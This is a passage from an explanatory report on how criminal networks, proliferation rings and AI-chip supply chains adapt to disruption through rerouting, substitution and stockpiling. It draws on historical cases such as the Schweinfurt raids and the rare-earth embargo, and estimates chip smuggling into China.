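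*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) modelled the response in more detail, using Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. The data list each person's contacts and roles, such as trader, driver, financier or broker. People had between one and nine roles, and mostly worked with people whose roles differed from their own.

In the model, each person repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with. Partners with complementary roles bring benefits, while working with others carries a risk of detection. Van Elteren and colleagues adjusted the model until its networks resembled the real ones, and limited the search for new partners to a person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They then simulated three interventions:

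- Arrests isolated people from the network.
- Recruiting informants turned criminals into non-criminals who kept their criminal contacts.
- Reintegration programmes gave people more social ties.

Many of the simulated networks returned to their previous level of crime, particularly after reintegration programmes or random arrests. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime, which agrees with the Mafia simulation, but the reduction was temporary. Across the simulations, crime ended up as much as 50% above or below its earlier level. According to a University of Amsterdam summary of the study, whose final version appeared in December 2025, networks under pressure often split into smaller, more specialised groups that are harder to monitor.

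Duijn and colleagues conclude that disruption eventually forces criminals to expose themselves, while van Elteren and colleagues find that it can hide them. Both Dutch studies simulated the recovery and used police data only to set the starting conditions.

Real police operations offer some support for the idea that networks recover quickly. In 2020, French, British and Dutch police arrested more than 800 people in Operation Venetic. Van Elteren and colleagues report that Dutch authorities seized massive quantities of drugs in Rotterdam only months later, and that British drug markets soon returned to record levels. Large seizures can also mean that police searched harder, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

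Removing hubs can work even in a network that adapts, if the attack is large enough. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated an online drug market using records of 16,847 sales between 7,295 users. Deleting the users most important to the network's structure was effective in large attacks. Deleting many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more sales than this when the attack reached only a small part of the market.

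### What decides whether the gap closes

A network can reconnect without new hubs. In the earlier example of ninety small nodes and ten hubs, removing the hubs lowered κ, the ratio that must exceed 2 for a giant component to exist, from 11.5 to 1.47. If the small nodes replace every lost link by linking to each other, each has two links again and κ rises to exactly 2. If ten of them also gain a third link, κ rises to about 2.16, and a network with these proportions has a giant component.

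The new links help only if they lead to somebody who can do what the hub did. Cavallaro and colleagues distinguish a criminal's connections from skills such as the chemical knowledge needed to make drugs. In the data of van Elteren and colleagues, traders are the most common role and electricians are much rarer. A group can therefore choose from many replacements for a trader but may have to wait to replace its only electrician.

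A simple calculation combines the scarcity of a role with the pace of enforcement. Suppose the holder of a position lasts for an average time *L* before the authorities remove them, and finding a replacement takes an average time *T*. Then

share of time the position is filled = *L* / (*L* + *T*)

If a reseller lasts ten months and a replacement takes one month to appear, the position is filled 91% of the time. To keep it empty half the time, the authorities would have to remove each new reseller after a month. If a replacement takes ten years instead, the position is filled only 8% of the time, and one removal every twenty years would keep it empty half the time.

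The formula treats *T* as fixed, but *T* depends on how many people are looking and how much they are willing to pay. A restriction that makes a product scarce increases the reward for supplying it, which tends to shorten *T* for roles that anyone with money can fill. Paying more shortens *T* much less for roles that require decades of experience.

### The nuclear precedent

The same issue arose with the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is hard to make. By the early 2000s, Pakistan and North Korea were supplying other developing countries, and neither belonged to the group of established exporters that had agreed to control such sales. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes an apparent barter deal between the two. North Korea provided plans for its Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in 1998. That year, Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory reportedly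 began sending North Korea blueprints and parts for uranium centrifuges.

Braun and Chyba argue that such countries could form "proliferation rings", trading among themselves for whatever each lacks. As the members learn to make more of the technology themselves, they need the established exporters less, and export controls eventually become useless. Braun and Chyba therefore recommend reducing countries' desire for the weapons as well as tightening controls.

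Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about removing hubs. Foreign help had not significantly shortened development times in Iran, North Korea and Libya, which Montgomery attributes to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that blueprints and parts do not convey. Countries without it can't easily help each other, so the network remains a star, with a few experienced suppliers such as Pakistan at the centre. Targeting the centre is the most effective way to break up a star, and Montgomery recommends doing so with a combination of benefits, credible threats and clear red lines, not by overthrowing governments.

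The disagreement is about whether customers can learn to become suppliers, and North Korea's later record partly supports each side. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, using plutonium from its own reactor. According to Braun and Chyba, its reactors seem to follow a 1950s British design available in the technical literature, so cutting off Pakistan would not have closed that route. North Korea did not show foreign visitors a working enrichment plant until 2010, about twelve years after the centrifuge deliveries reportedly began, so the need for tacit knowledge seems to have delayed it without stopping it.

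For AI chips, Montgomery's argument applies to manufacturers such as ASML, whose unwritten knowledge a Chinese rival can't buy from a trading company. It doesn't apply to finished chips, because a buyer doesn't need to know how to make them, only how to use them, which millions of programmers know.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

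Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations together allege were diverted or went missing. It then adds an allowance for undetected cases and subtracts one for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the amount each is likely to sell. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and their ranges largely overlap.

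Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median of the total.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
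| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) could trace only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, but it examined just six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

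Smuggling also responds to the rules. When the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese buyers turned to the black market, and the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips by July. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20 chips. If those imports were spread evenly over fifteen months, China would have lost about 44,000 H100-equivalents in three months without them, about as many as the smugglers delivered.

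The match in computing power is partly a coincidence. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, and the unit leaves out memory, which is the H20's main strength. By value, smugglers replaced less than a third of the lost trade. They nearly matched the lost computing power because many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far more powerful than the H20. A ban on a weaker chip can therefore push buyers towards a stronger one.

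Smuggled chips, however, can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and at those prices a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. If rerouting fully replaced the lost supply, the price would come back down. Smuggling also supplies some high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips.

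### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could generally rent chips legally in data centres abroad if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese provider, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

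Estimates of how much computing power China rents vary widely. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent, and that Chinese rentals could add over 60% to the computing power inside China. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total. If smuggled chips are a third of what is inside China, as Epoch AI estimates, Grunewald's figure implies that renting adds no more than about a third to the computing power there. The US government may not know the true amount either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out, it would need to require data-centre companies to identify their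 customers.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies based in the United States.

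Chinese companies and Nvidia both began to adapt before the rule existed. A week earlier, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centres to reserve capacity because they expected new restrictions. Nvidia had already said that it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

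Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes the first effects. Companies that sell Nvidia chips have told data-centre firms that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers. Thousands of B300 chips, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers, are for sale, and data centres in Asia are looking for American buyers. B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month.

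Other customers are getting the chips more cheaply, as expected when a rule bars a buyer but leaves the supplier in business. After only a few weeks, it is too early to tell whether Chinese developers will find other data centres, turn back to smuggled chips or make do with less. The exception for American companies may leave a gap. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, though the exception may not cover firms with Chinese parent companies.

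### Resellers and lithography makers

Reselling chips takes money and contacts but no rare skill. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and journalists working separately in 2024 counted 70 to 100 sellers. Selling the chips is legal within China. According to financing documents described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, companies with no background in chips can fill two consecutive positions in the supply chain.

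Large intermediaries are harder to replace. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of them in an audit but later said it had identified substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

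Few traders can place orders worth billions of dollars without attracting attention, so removing one of these intermediaries may reduce the flow of chips for some time. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may already have reduced it. But investigators are most likely to notice large schemes, so the rest of the market could be much less concentrated than the list suggests.

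Lithography machines are very hard to replace, since a rival would have to match decades of work at ASML. An intermediary could not get around a ban by buying an EUV machine for someone else, because ASML has so few customers that it would know where each machine went. A diverted machine would also still need ASML's software and maintenance. Chips are easier to divert, because Nvidia alone makes millions a year and each works without further help from its manufacturer.

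This difference helps explain why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the controls on chipmaking equipment as the first bottleneck for China's own production. New intermediaries can restore a supply of finished chips, but only a new manufacturer can restore a supply of EUV machines. When a reseller closes, its customers notice at the next missed delivery and may have found another reseller by the following month. A ban on machines is harder to route around, but it takes years to have its effect, as in the toolmaker example.

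## How does substitution weaken a cut?

A buyer who can't find another seller of a restricted product may still be able to do without it. The scarcest-input rule excludes this possibility because it assumes that a factory has one fixed recipe. In practice, manufacturers can often change the recipe at some cost, and the damage from a cut depends on that cost and how much time they have.

### A formula for imperfect substitutes

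Economists often describe partial replacement with the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = *A* × [α*X*^ρ + (1 − α)*Z*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *Y* is output.
- *X* is the quantity of the restricted input and *Z* the quantity of everything else. Both are multiples of their level before the restriction, so both start at 1.
- *A* is productivity, or how much the producer gets out of given inputs.
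- α is the weight of the restricted input, a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market it equals the input's share of total cost before the restriction.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of *X* rises by 1% relative to that of *Z*, producers reduce their use of *X* relative to *Z* by σ%.
- ρ restates σ in the form that the formula needs.

When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to *Y* = *A* × *X*^α × *Z*^(1−α). When σ is 0, it becomes the scarcest-input rule, in which output is *A* times the smaller of *X* and *Z*.

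Suppose the restricted input has a weight of 0.2 and its supply falls by 90% while everything else stays the same. Then *X* is 0.1 and *Z* is 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output falls from 1 to 1/(0.2/0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.36, a loss of 64%. The table gives the loss for other elasticities and cuts.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut | Complete cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
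| 0.5 | 2% | 17% | 64% | 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 25% | 36% |

A small cut reduces output only slightly more for a producer that can substitute other inputs a little than for one that can substitute them easily. If the input is cut off completely, production stops unless the elasticity of substitution is above 1, because only then can the producer do without that input.

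The elasticity usually rises with time, since a producer can change more in a year than in a week. Suppose a factory has enough labour and materials for 100 motors a week, and each motor contains ten grams of a rare metal. Another known design needs only two grams but takes 25% more labour. If the supply of the metal falls by 80%, the factory can make only 20 motors in the first week. Once it has retooled for the other design, it has enough metal for 100 motors but only enough labour for 80, so it makes 80. Each design has an elasticity of zero on its own. The factory can substitute labour for metal only by changing designs, and new designs take time to develop and introduce.

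### The raids on Schweinfurt

An economy can also be more flexible than any of its factories, as the Allied bombing of Germany's ball-bearing industry showed in 1943. In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, had ordered a study of how far bombing could weaken Germany before an invasion. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, the study committee included a historian and a banker from J. P. Morgan but no specialist in industrial engineering. The committee concluded that destroying a few essential industries was better than slightly damaging many, and it ranked ball bearings second among its targets, after aircraft.

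Ball bearings let shafts turn with little friction, and nearly every fast-moving machine contained them. A typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt*, and a large anti-aircraft gun used 47. About half of Germany's bearing output came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. British and American experts believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical and that Germany had not done it. The committee expected the shortage to affect German equipment within a month.

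*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces this reasoning to the economist Wassily Leontief, who worked for American intelligence during the war. His input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. If every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, planners can use such a table to find the part whose loss would stop the most production. Arthur Harris, the head of the British bomber force, dismissed such objectives as "panacea targets".

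American bombers first attacked the bearing plants at Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on captured German records, found that the plants' output in September was 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October hit the three largest plants. According to *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, 2010), Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, put the losses at 38% of production after the first raid and 67% of Schweinfurt's capacity after the second. But the bombing damaged the factory buildings much more than the machines inside. After the October raid, Allied analysts estimated that Germany had lost more than half of its capacity to make bearings, but the raid had damaged only about 10% of the machines, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

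The Americans lost 36 bombers over Schweinfurt in August and 60 in October, when the losses were more than a fifth of the bombers that set out across the Channel. They did not return for four months. In that time, the German government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials and moved much of the bearing production elsewhere. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing where they could, and manufacturers drew on their stocks.

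Accounts of those stocks differ. Speer remembered that reserves would last only six to eight weeks and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's output. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes large basic stocks and aircraft factories already well supplied with bearings. Both accounts could be true if most of the reserves were in the factories that used bearings rather than those that made them. By February 1944 the dispersal had made Schweinfurt only about 60% as valuable a target as it had been the previous October, and by autumn production was back at its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production.

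The economist Mançur Olson explained this result in 1962. As VoxEU, a website for economic research, summarises his argument, Germany had been using a high proportion of its ball bearings where plain bearings would do. If that share was 60%, the country could lose 60% of its ball bearings without losing any essential production, even though no aircraft engine could run without them. Olson argued that whether something is a necessity depends on how people use it. He concluded that models with fixed proportions, such as Leontief's, predict a crippling blow from the loss of any essential input only because they leave out substitution.

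Britain's food supply in the same war supports this view. Before the war, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat, fats and sugar. By 1942, German submarines and a shortage of shipping had halved food imports. People still ate about as many calories as before, because farmers ploughed up grassland and households replaced meat and sugar with bread and potatoes.

These substitutions used up materials and reduced output. Harrison and Voth report that Germany relocated 4,100 factories of all kinds in the year to November 1944, which took more than 70% of the available building materials. Small, scattered factories were less efficient and depended more on the railways, which the Allies later bombed. The Germans estimated that dispersal reduced the output of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half of its potential between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

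Substitution alone may not explain why the raids failed. Speer thought the Allies had wasted a success by not returning, and the Survey also judged that further attacks in 1943 might have made the shortage critical. Correll agrees. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, points out that measuring the effect of any single raid would require a model of the whole German war economy, which nobody has built. Schweinfurt is therefore good evidence that an economy can absorb a partial, temporary cut. Its plants made half of the national output, so when their production fell to 35% of its earlier level, Germany lost only about a third of its supply.

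The campaign against synthetic oil shows what a deeper and more lasting cut can do. Germany made its aviation fuel in thirteen main plants, which were too large and complex to disperse quickly. From May 1944 the Allies bombed them, waited for repairs, and bombed them again. Up to 350,000 people repaired and rebuilt the plants, but the largest, at Leuna, averaged only 9% of its capacity over the following year. Monthly output of aviation fuel from the synthetic plants fell 97%, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The German air force reduced pilot training, and early in 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no fuel.

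Olson accepted this case as a limit to substitution. Germany was already using synthetic oil as a substitute for the crude oil it lacked, so it had few alternatives left.

An export control can be more like the oil campaign than the raids on Schweinfurt, because a government can keep refusing licences every month without combat losses. But an export control doesn't destroy anything in the target country, so engineers there can work on a replacement undisturbed.

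### The rare-earth embargo of 2010

In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China restricted its exports of rare earths to Japan and then to other countries. China was nearly the only producer of most of these metals, and Japanese industry was a major buyer. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode because it looked like a best case for an effective sanction, but they found that Japan adjusted and avoided most of the harm. In their view, estimates of what sanctions cost a country are unreliable if they ignore how the market for the restricted product can respond.

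Under the wider restrictions, rare earth prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the controls after a World Trade Organization ruling. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affected industries that use rare earths. It calculates how much of each element every manufacturing industry needs and how easily other materials can replace it, and compares heavily exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010.

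Outside China, the exposed industries produced a surge of patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Their productivity and exports also rose relative to those of other industries. In an industry whose sensitivity to rare earths was one standard deviation above average, exports grew by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with the years before. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan. In China, where rare earths remained plentiful, comparable industries had no such export growth and became relatively less productive.

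Rare earths were hard to replace when this innovation happened. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in most industries. The production function explains why a low elasticity can encourage innovation. In the earlier example of a 90% cut, suppose that each input's price equals the value of what one more unit would produce. If the elasticity is 2, the restricted input's share of total cost falls from 20% to about 7%, because buyers switch to other inputs. If it is 0.5, the share rises to 71%, so an invention that saves some of the input is worth much more than before the cut. At an elasticity of 0.5, an invention that let one unit do the work of three would reduce the loss of output from 64% to 32%.

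In Alfaro and colleagues' model, China's restrictions on rare earths cause large losses elsewhere and a boom in China if technology stays fixed. When companies have time to direct their research towards using less of them, the losses outside China almost disappear.

However, the embargo was never complete. Rare earths usually make up a tiny part of a product, so many buyers could pay even ten times the old price. Users of rare earths developed most of the new technology, and it did not end China's dominance as a supplier. When China restricted magnets in 2025, Ford still had no substitute it could use at short notice.

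### Substitutes in AI chips

China is now using or developing a substitute for every main input that the chip controls restrict. The table shows the situation in late 2026, based on Epoch AI's analysis.

| Restricted product | Substitute | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Repeated exposures with DUV machines | About half of TSMC's transistor density; slower production | In mass production at SMIC |
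| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Memory similar to the low-power type in phones | Half the bandwidth of Huawei's previous chip | In mass production since early 2026 |
| Nvidia's best chips | Larger groups of linked Huawei chips | More power, space and breakdowns | 384-chip system on sale; 8,192-chip system due by year's end |
| Foreign HBM | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Two generations behind | Growing from a small base |
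| Advanced lithography machines | Chinese-built machines | Years of development | Unlikely before 2030 |

SMIC prints its finest layers as several coarser patterns, one after another, so a layer that needs three exposures takes roughly three times as much machine time as one that needs a single exposure. Each extra step can also introduce defects. If thirty extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, together they would spoil about 26%.

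Large dies suffer most, because a single defect can ruin the whole die. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and under the simplest model of random defects, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. These are the approximate sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 and Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to get more working chips out of SMIC's factories, since many of the earlier dies had come from TSMC. Each package has about 40% less logic silicon as a result.

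The method is also approaching its limits. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, reaching four times the present level in late 2028. But SMIC's next process is likely to increase transistor density by only 20%, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies and more dies per package. Bigger packages can fail in more ways, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but it does not expect to use this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia plans to ship stacked logic two years earlier, on a much denser process.

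**Ordinary memory.** The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM and moves 4 terabytes of data per second. The 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, and moves 1.6 terabytes per second.

The lost bandwidth matters more when an AI model generates an answer than when it processes the question. The model first processes the whole question at once, a stage called prefill, which is limited mostly by the speed of the chip's logic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode, and must read its stored parameters again for every piece. If a model had to read 100 gigabytes of parameters each time, the 950PR could generate at most 16 pieces a second for a single user, and the 950DT at most 40. Serving many users at once raises the total, but the chip with less bandwidth remains at a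 disadvantage.

Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for chips that do decode. Olson described the same adjustment in the ball-bearing industry, where the scarce product went to the uses that needed it most. The 950PR makes up half of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Yet Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips of this kind, which suggests the company regards ordinary memory as a stopgap. New methods of running AI models could reduce the need for bandwidth and make the substitute more useful, but they would also help Nvidia's customers.

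A buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips can link a larger number of other chips instead. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks to work on one task, whereas Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in a single rack. Each chip in the CloudMatrix can exchange data with the others at 400 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed in Nvidia's rack. Connecting so many chips also takes more switches and optical links, which use electricity and sometimes fail.

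In Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips, distant chips will have to share some of their connections. The system's performance will depend on whether software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. A model with many specialised parts may suit it well, because Huawei can spread those parts over many chips. But Huawei has not published measurements of how fast data can cross the whole system.

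How many weaker chips it takes to replace a strong one depends on the task. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic per second as an Ascend 950, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs $40,000 and a 950DT costs $20,000. At those prices, two Huawei chips match the bandwidth of one B300 for the same money, but matching its arithmetic takes almost seven, which cost about $135,000. Both comparisons overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, couldn't finish training a model on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's.

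Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's can also worsen China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the input it is shortest of. Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, so matching them with Huawei's HBM-based chips takes about 2.7 times as much HBM. Epoch AI expects this ratio to reach nine by 2028.

CXMT can relieve that shortage only as fast as it converts its factories to HBM. At the end of 2025, it was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Together with better yields and XMC's smaller output, this would reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73 times to 11 times by 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will want some of that memory too.

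Lithography is the slowest input to replace, and the substitute for EUV still depends on foreign DUV machines, which the MATCH Act would restrict. Like Germany's synthetic oil, this substitute is itself open to attack. The comparison is imperfect because SMIC could keep using its existing machines for some time, whereas an army can burn its fuel only once.

### Would tighter controls create a Chinese rival?

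ASML has argued that the harder it is for China to buy foreign machines, the faster China will learn to build its own. The results for rare earths support part of this argument, since a severe shortage of an input with no good substitute did lead to more innovation. But most of that innovation helped companies use less rare earth material. Building a rival to ASML is more like replacing China's rare-earth refineries, which other countries have still not managed on a large scale.

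A Chinese rival to ASML needs customers as well as engineers. As long as Chinese chipmakers can buy ASML's machines, few of them have a reason to risk production on an untested Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker earns little and doesn't learn how its machines perform in a real factory. A ban would remove the better product and leave those customers to the local supplier. On this view, a ban does more to create a rival by ending ASML's sales than by strengthening national determination.

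AI chips provide some evidence for this mechanism. Export controls have pushed more Chinese AI developers onto Huawei's chips. These developers find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then correct. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make the software competitive, but it remains years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so Chinese developers of such machines have faced no competition from it at home. Epoch AI still does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030, although China should have made the most progress on them if a protected market were enough. Protection may work better for DUV machines, because the technology is older and Chinese factories have years of experience with the machines they would be replacing.

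Allowing sales again would not remove Chinese firms' incentive to replace foreign suppliers, because after several years of restrictions they already have reason to doubt that foreign supplies will last. This weakens the argument against further controls, which also assumes that China would try less hard without them. Alfaro and colleagues make a similar point about China's rare earth embargo, which was temporary but revealed that China was willing to use its exports as a weapon. Renewed sales would give Chinese factories good machines to use while local toolmakers improved, and Beijing could still protect its own suppliers, as it did when it discouraged purchases of the H20.

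Even if ASML is right about the speed of Chinese toolmaking, a ban may still achieve its purpose for a while. Suppose that with open sales China would get all the machines it wanted and develop an equal rival in fifteen years, while a ban would cut its supply to 30% of that but bring the rival forward to year ten. Over that decade the ban would deny China seven years' worth of machines, but the market, and the power to restrict it, would be lost five years sooner. If repeated exposures, used equipment and local machines kept the supply at 70% instead, the ban would deny China only three years' worth of machines, with the same loss five years sooner.

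## How long can stockpiles delay the effect?

A stockpile helps a factory in the first months after its supply is cut, when a substitute may still be years away. German manufacturers drew on stored ball bearings after the raids on Schweinfurt, and Huawei made many of its AI chips in 2025 from foreign memory and processor dies it had stored. How long a buyer can rely on a stockpile depends on its size and how fast it shrinks.

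### Stock divided by the gap

delay = stock ÷ (use − remaining supply)

Suppose a factory uses 100 imported parts a month and has 600 in its warehouse when a ban stops all deliveries. It can run as before for six months. If smugglers bring in 40 parts a month, the stock shrinks by only 60 a month and lasts ten months. If a new design also reduces the factory's needs to 70 parts a month, the stock lasts twenty months. Rerouting and substitution therefore make a stock last longer, and if the rerouted deliveries cover the reduced need, it never runs out.

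Growth shortens the delay. If the factory had planned to double its output and needed 200 parts a month, the same stock and smuggled supply would keep it going for less than four months.

The ban does not reduce the factory's output until the stock runs out. In the case with smuggling and no new design, output stays at its old level for ten months and then falls by 60%. Someone judging the ban by output would call it a failure in the ninth month and a success in the eleventh. Rationing parts earlier would soften the fall but would not increase the total the factory can make.

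### Notice before a ban

Buyers who see a ban coming can build up their stock before it starts. Each month, the stock grows by the number of parts delivered minus the number used. If the factory learns of the ban three months ahead and can get 300 parts a month until then, it adds 600 parts to its stock and doubles the delay.

The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung delivered 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough memory for 875,000 chips, more than the roughly 800,000 AI chips of all types that Huawei made in 2025.

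Officials and the press had also signalled the ban for months. Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to win the big Western AI chip designers as customers. A similar rush to stockpile would be harder in 2026, when even Nvidia is short of memory.

Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern for chipmaking machines. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules, and their own governments adopt similar rules six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders for years' worth of equipment, and Japanese toolmakers earn extra for quick delivery. Expecting a ban can have the same effect. The memory maker CXMT expected the United States to blacklist it in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but it was still not on the list in September 2025.

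A government can leave companies less time to stockpile by giving shorter notice. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after its publication in November 2026, although Chinese companies had already begun to reserve capacity. Congress can't surprise anyone this way with the MATCH Act, which it has debated in public since April.

### Do stocks work better than rerouting?

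*The moderating impact of supply network topology on the effectiveness of risk management* (Ledwoch, Yasarcan and Brintrup, 2018) compared the two responses in simulated supply networks. Each network had 103 firms and 472 links, the same size as a real one. Some networks had randomly placed links, and the others were scale-free. At the end of each network, one manufacturer faced steady demand of 1,400 units a week for 500 weeks.

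Each week, firms failed at random with a probability of either 0.5% or 10%, and they stayed closed for one or five weeks. In some runs, firms kept a stock equal to a normal week's orders. In others, they moved their orders from a failed supplier to their remaining suppliers.

With rare, short failures and no precautions, firms in the scale-free networks filled 96% of their orders on average, compared with 75% in the random networks. Stockpiles raised this percentage in both kinds of network, whatever the pattern of failures. Rerouting orders to other suppliers did worse in most cases. After a short failure, the original supplier recovered before the new orders took effect. After a long one, rerouting helped the random networks, but in the scale-free networks it helped only the final manufacturer, because most firms had few other suppliers. The alternative suppliers also had their own customers,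 so the sudden extra orders caused backlogs elsewhere.

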